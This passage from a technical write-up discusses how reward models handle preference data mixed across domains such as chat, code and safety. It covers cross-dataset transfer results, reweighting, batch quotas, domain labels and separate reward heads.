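Arena data was best for predicting Arena votes but worse than the mixture elsewhere. UltraFeedback nearly matched the mixture's average, so mixing sources isn't the only way to get broad coverage. These datasets differ in size, labels and responses, and the comparison doesn't test different ratios of the same sources.

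*Omni-Reward* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mix of text, image and video preferences generalised better across tasks than those trained on one type. Media differ from one another more than text domains do, so this is only indirect evidence about mixing chat and code.

Developers still mix domains in reward-model training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 40,000 of them from HelpSteer3, which covers general questions, science, code and several languages. NVIDIA also created pairs in which a stronger language model gave the worse response, which guards against the reward model favoring the stronger model's style.

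### Tests on unseen datasets

Le and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on one dataset works on others with the same broad purpose. Their main experiments used labels from a weaker model, but they also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the original labels. The table shows the Llama results on helpfulness.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
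| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.7 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpful data than a model trained on the Anthropic data itself. The gap averaged 5.2 points across two model families and both helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness alone it averaged 8.4, which implies an average of about 2 for harmlessness. Models seem to differ more in which answers they rate as helpful than in which they rate as harmless, at least on these datasets.

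The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and instructions, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. HelpSteer3 also supplied far fewer training pairs than Anthropic's dataset. Still, the results show that a shared label such as "helpful" doesn't guarantee that a reward model will transfer between datasets.

When the weaker model supplied the labels, the average gap on unseen datasets was 6.4 points after ordinary training. Adding a penalty that kept the reward model's internal states close to those of the original language model reduced the gap to 5.5 points. One model trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic's helpful data than the weak model that had supplied its labels.

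### Comparing four controls

A developer can change how much weight each domain gets, how batches combine domains, what information the model receives about the domain, or whether domains share a model. These options differ in what information the reward model needs when it is in use.

| Control | Needed to score a response | If the domain label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting sources | Nothing extra | During training, the pair gets the wrong weight |
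| Domain quotas in batches | Nothing extra | During training, the batch has the wrong mix |
| Domain marked in the input | The prompt's domain | The model may apply another domain's standard |
| Separate models or heads | A domain label or a way to choose between them | The wrong model or head may score the response |

Reweighting domains can't correct an imbalance within a domain, because it doesn't change the win rate there. If coding pairs count twice as much as chat pairs in the opening example, the longer response's weighted win rate falls from 50% to 40%. A model with a single length preference will then favour shorter responses in both domains. A model that separates the domains can still favour longer chat responses and shorter code, each by a reward margin of 1.39.

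*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns weights that improve a reward model on a chosen target, such as expert questions from Arena. This avoids setting the weights by hand but requires labelled examples from the target. Its expert set has 3,000 pairs for choosing weights and 547 for testing. With a test set that small, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small improvements would be hard to detect.

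Batch composition matters because the network updates after each batch. In the opening example, a chat-only batch pushes a shared length weight up and a code-only batch pushes it down. In a mixed batch, these effects cancel before the update. Small learning rates and frequent switching between domains should reduce the difference between mixed and single-domain batches, but a long final run of coding batches could leave the model favouring short responses.

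Random mixing can also leave a rare domain out of a batch. If safety pairs make up 10% of the data, a random batch of 16 pairs has about a 19% chance of containing none. Setting a quota for each domain prevents this. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a generative reward model with equal quotas for mathematics, code and safety in every batch, although its dataset is already nearly balanced.

The effect of batching by domain can depend on other training choices. InternLM2's developers limited each batch to 16,384 tokens, regardless of the number of pairs. With single-domain batches, that limit would allow 32 chat pairs of 512 tokens but only eight coding pairs of 2,048 tokens. If the loss were averaged within each batch, each coding pair would count four times as much as each chat pair. Single-domain batches would also change the effect of the sum-to-zero penalty that Hong and colleagues proposed. Average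 scores of +3 for chat and −3 for code cancel in an evenly mixed batch, but the penalty applies to both when the domains are in separate batches. No published experiment appears to compare single-domain and mixed batches for reward models while keeping the pairs fixed.

Marking the domain gives the model information the prompt may lack, but someone has to supply the right mark whenever the model scores a response. If a coding prompt carries a chat mark, the model could add 1.39 for the longer response when it should subtract 1.39, or it might ignore the mark and recognise the code. A developer can check which happens by scoring the same test pairs with the correct mark, a wrong mark and no mark. This check matters because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models, which received the intended standard as an input, barely beat guessing on combinations of prompts and standards absent from training.

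Separate heads need less compute than separate models because they share most of the network. *MiCRo* (2025) trained several heads on pooled data from HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, and reports higher accuracy on RewardBench than the 87.4% average of a single reward model. Each head learns different preferences, and a router weights the heads according to context. The router's predictions replace hand-written domain labels, but they can be wrong and need testing.

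A fixed set of models or heads may also fail to cover a new domain. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes this argument and proposes giving a reward model a few examples of the relevant preferences when it scores a response. The developer then needs examples instead of a domain label, and examples from the wrong domain could mislead the model just as a wrong label could.

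*RM-OPD* trains specialist models in mathematics, code and safety, then trains one final model to match the relevant specialist's judgements. Only the final model is used after training, and its input contains no domain label, so a missing label can't cause an error at that stage. A wrong label during training would still send the prompt to the wrong specialist. No controlled experiment appears to have compared this approach with reweighting, domain marks and separate heads on the same preference pairs.
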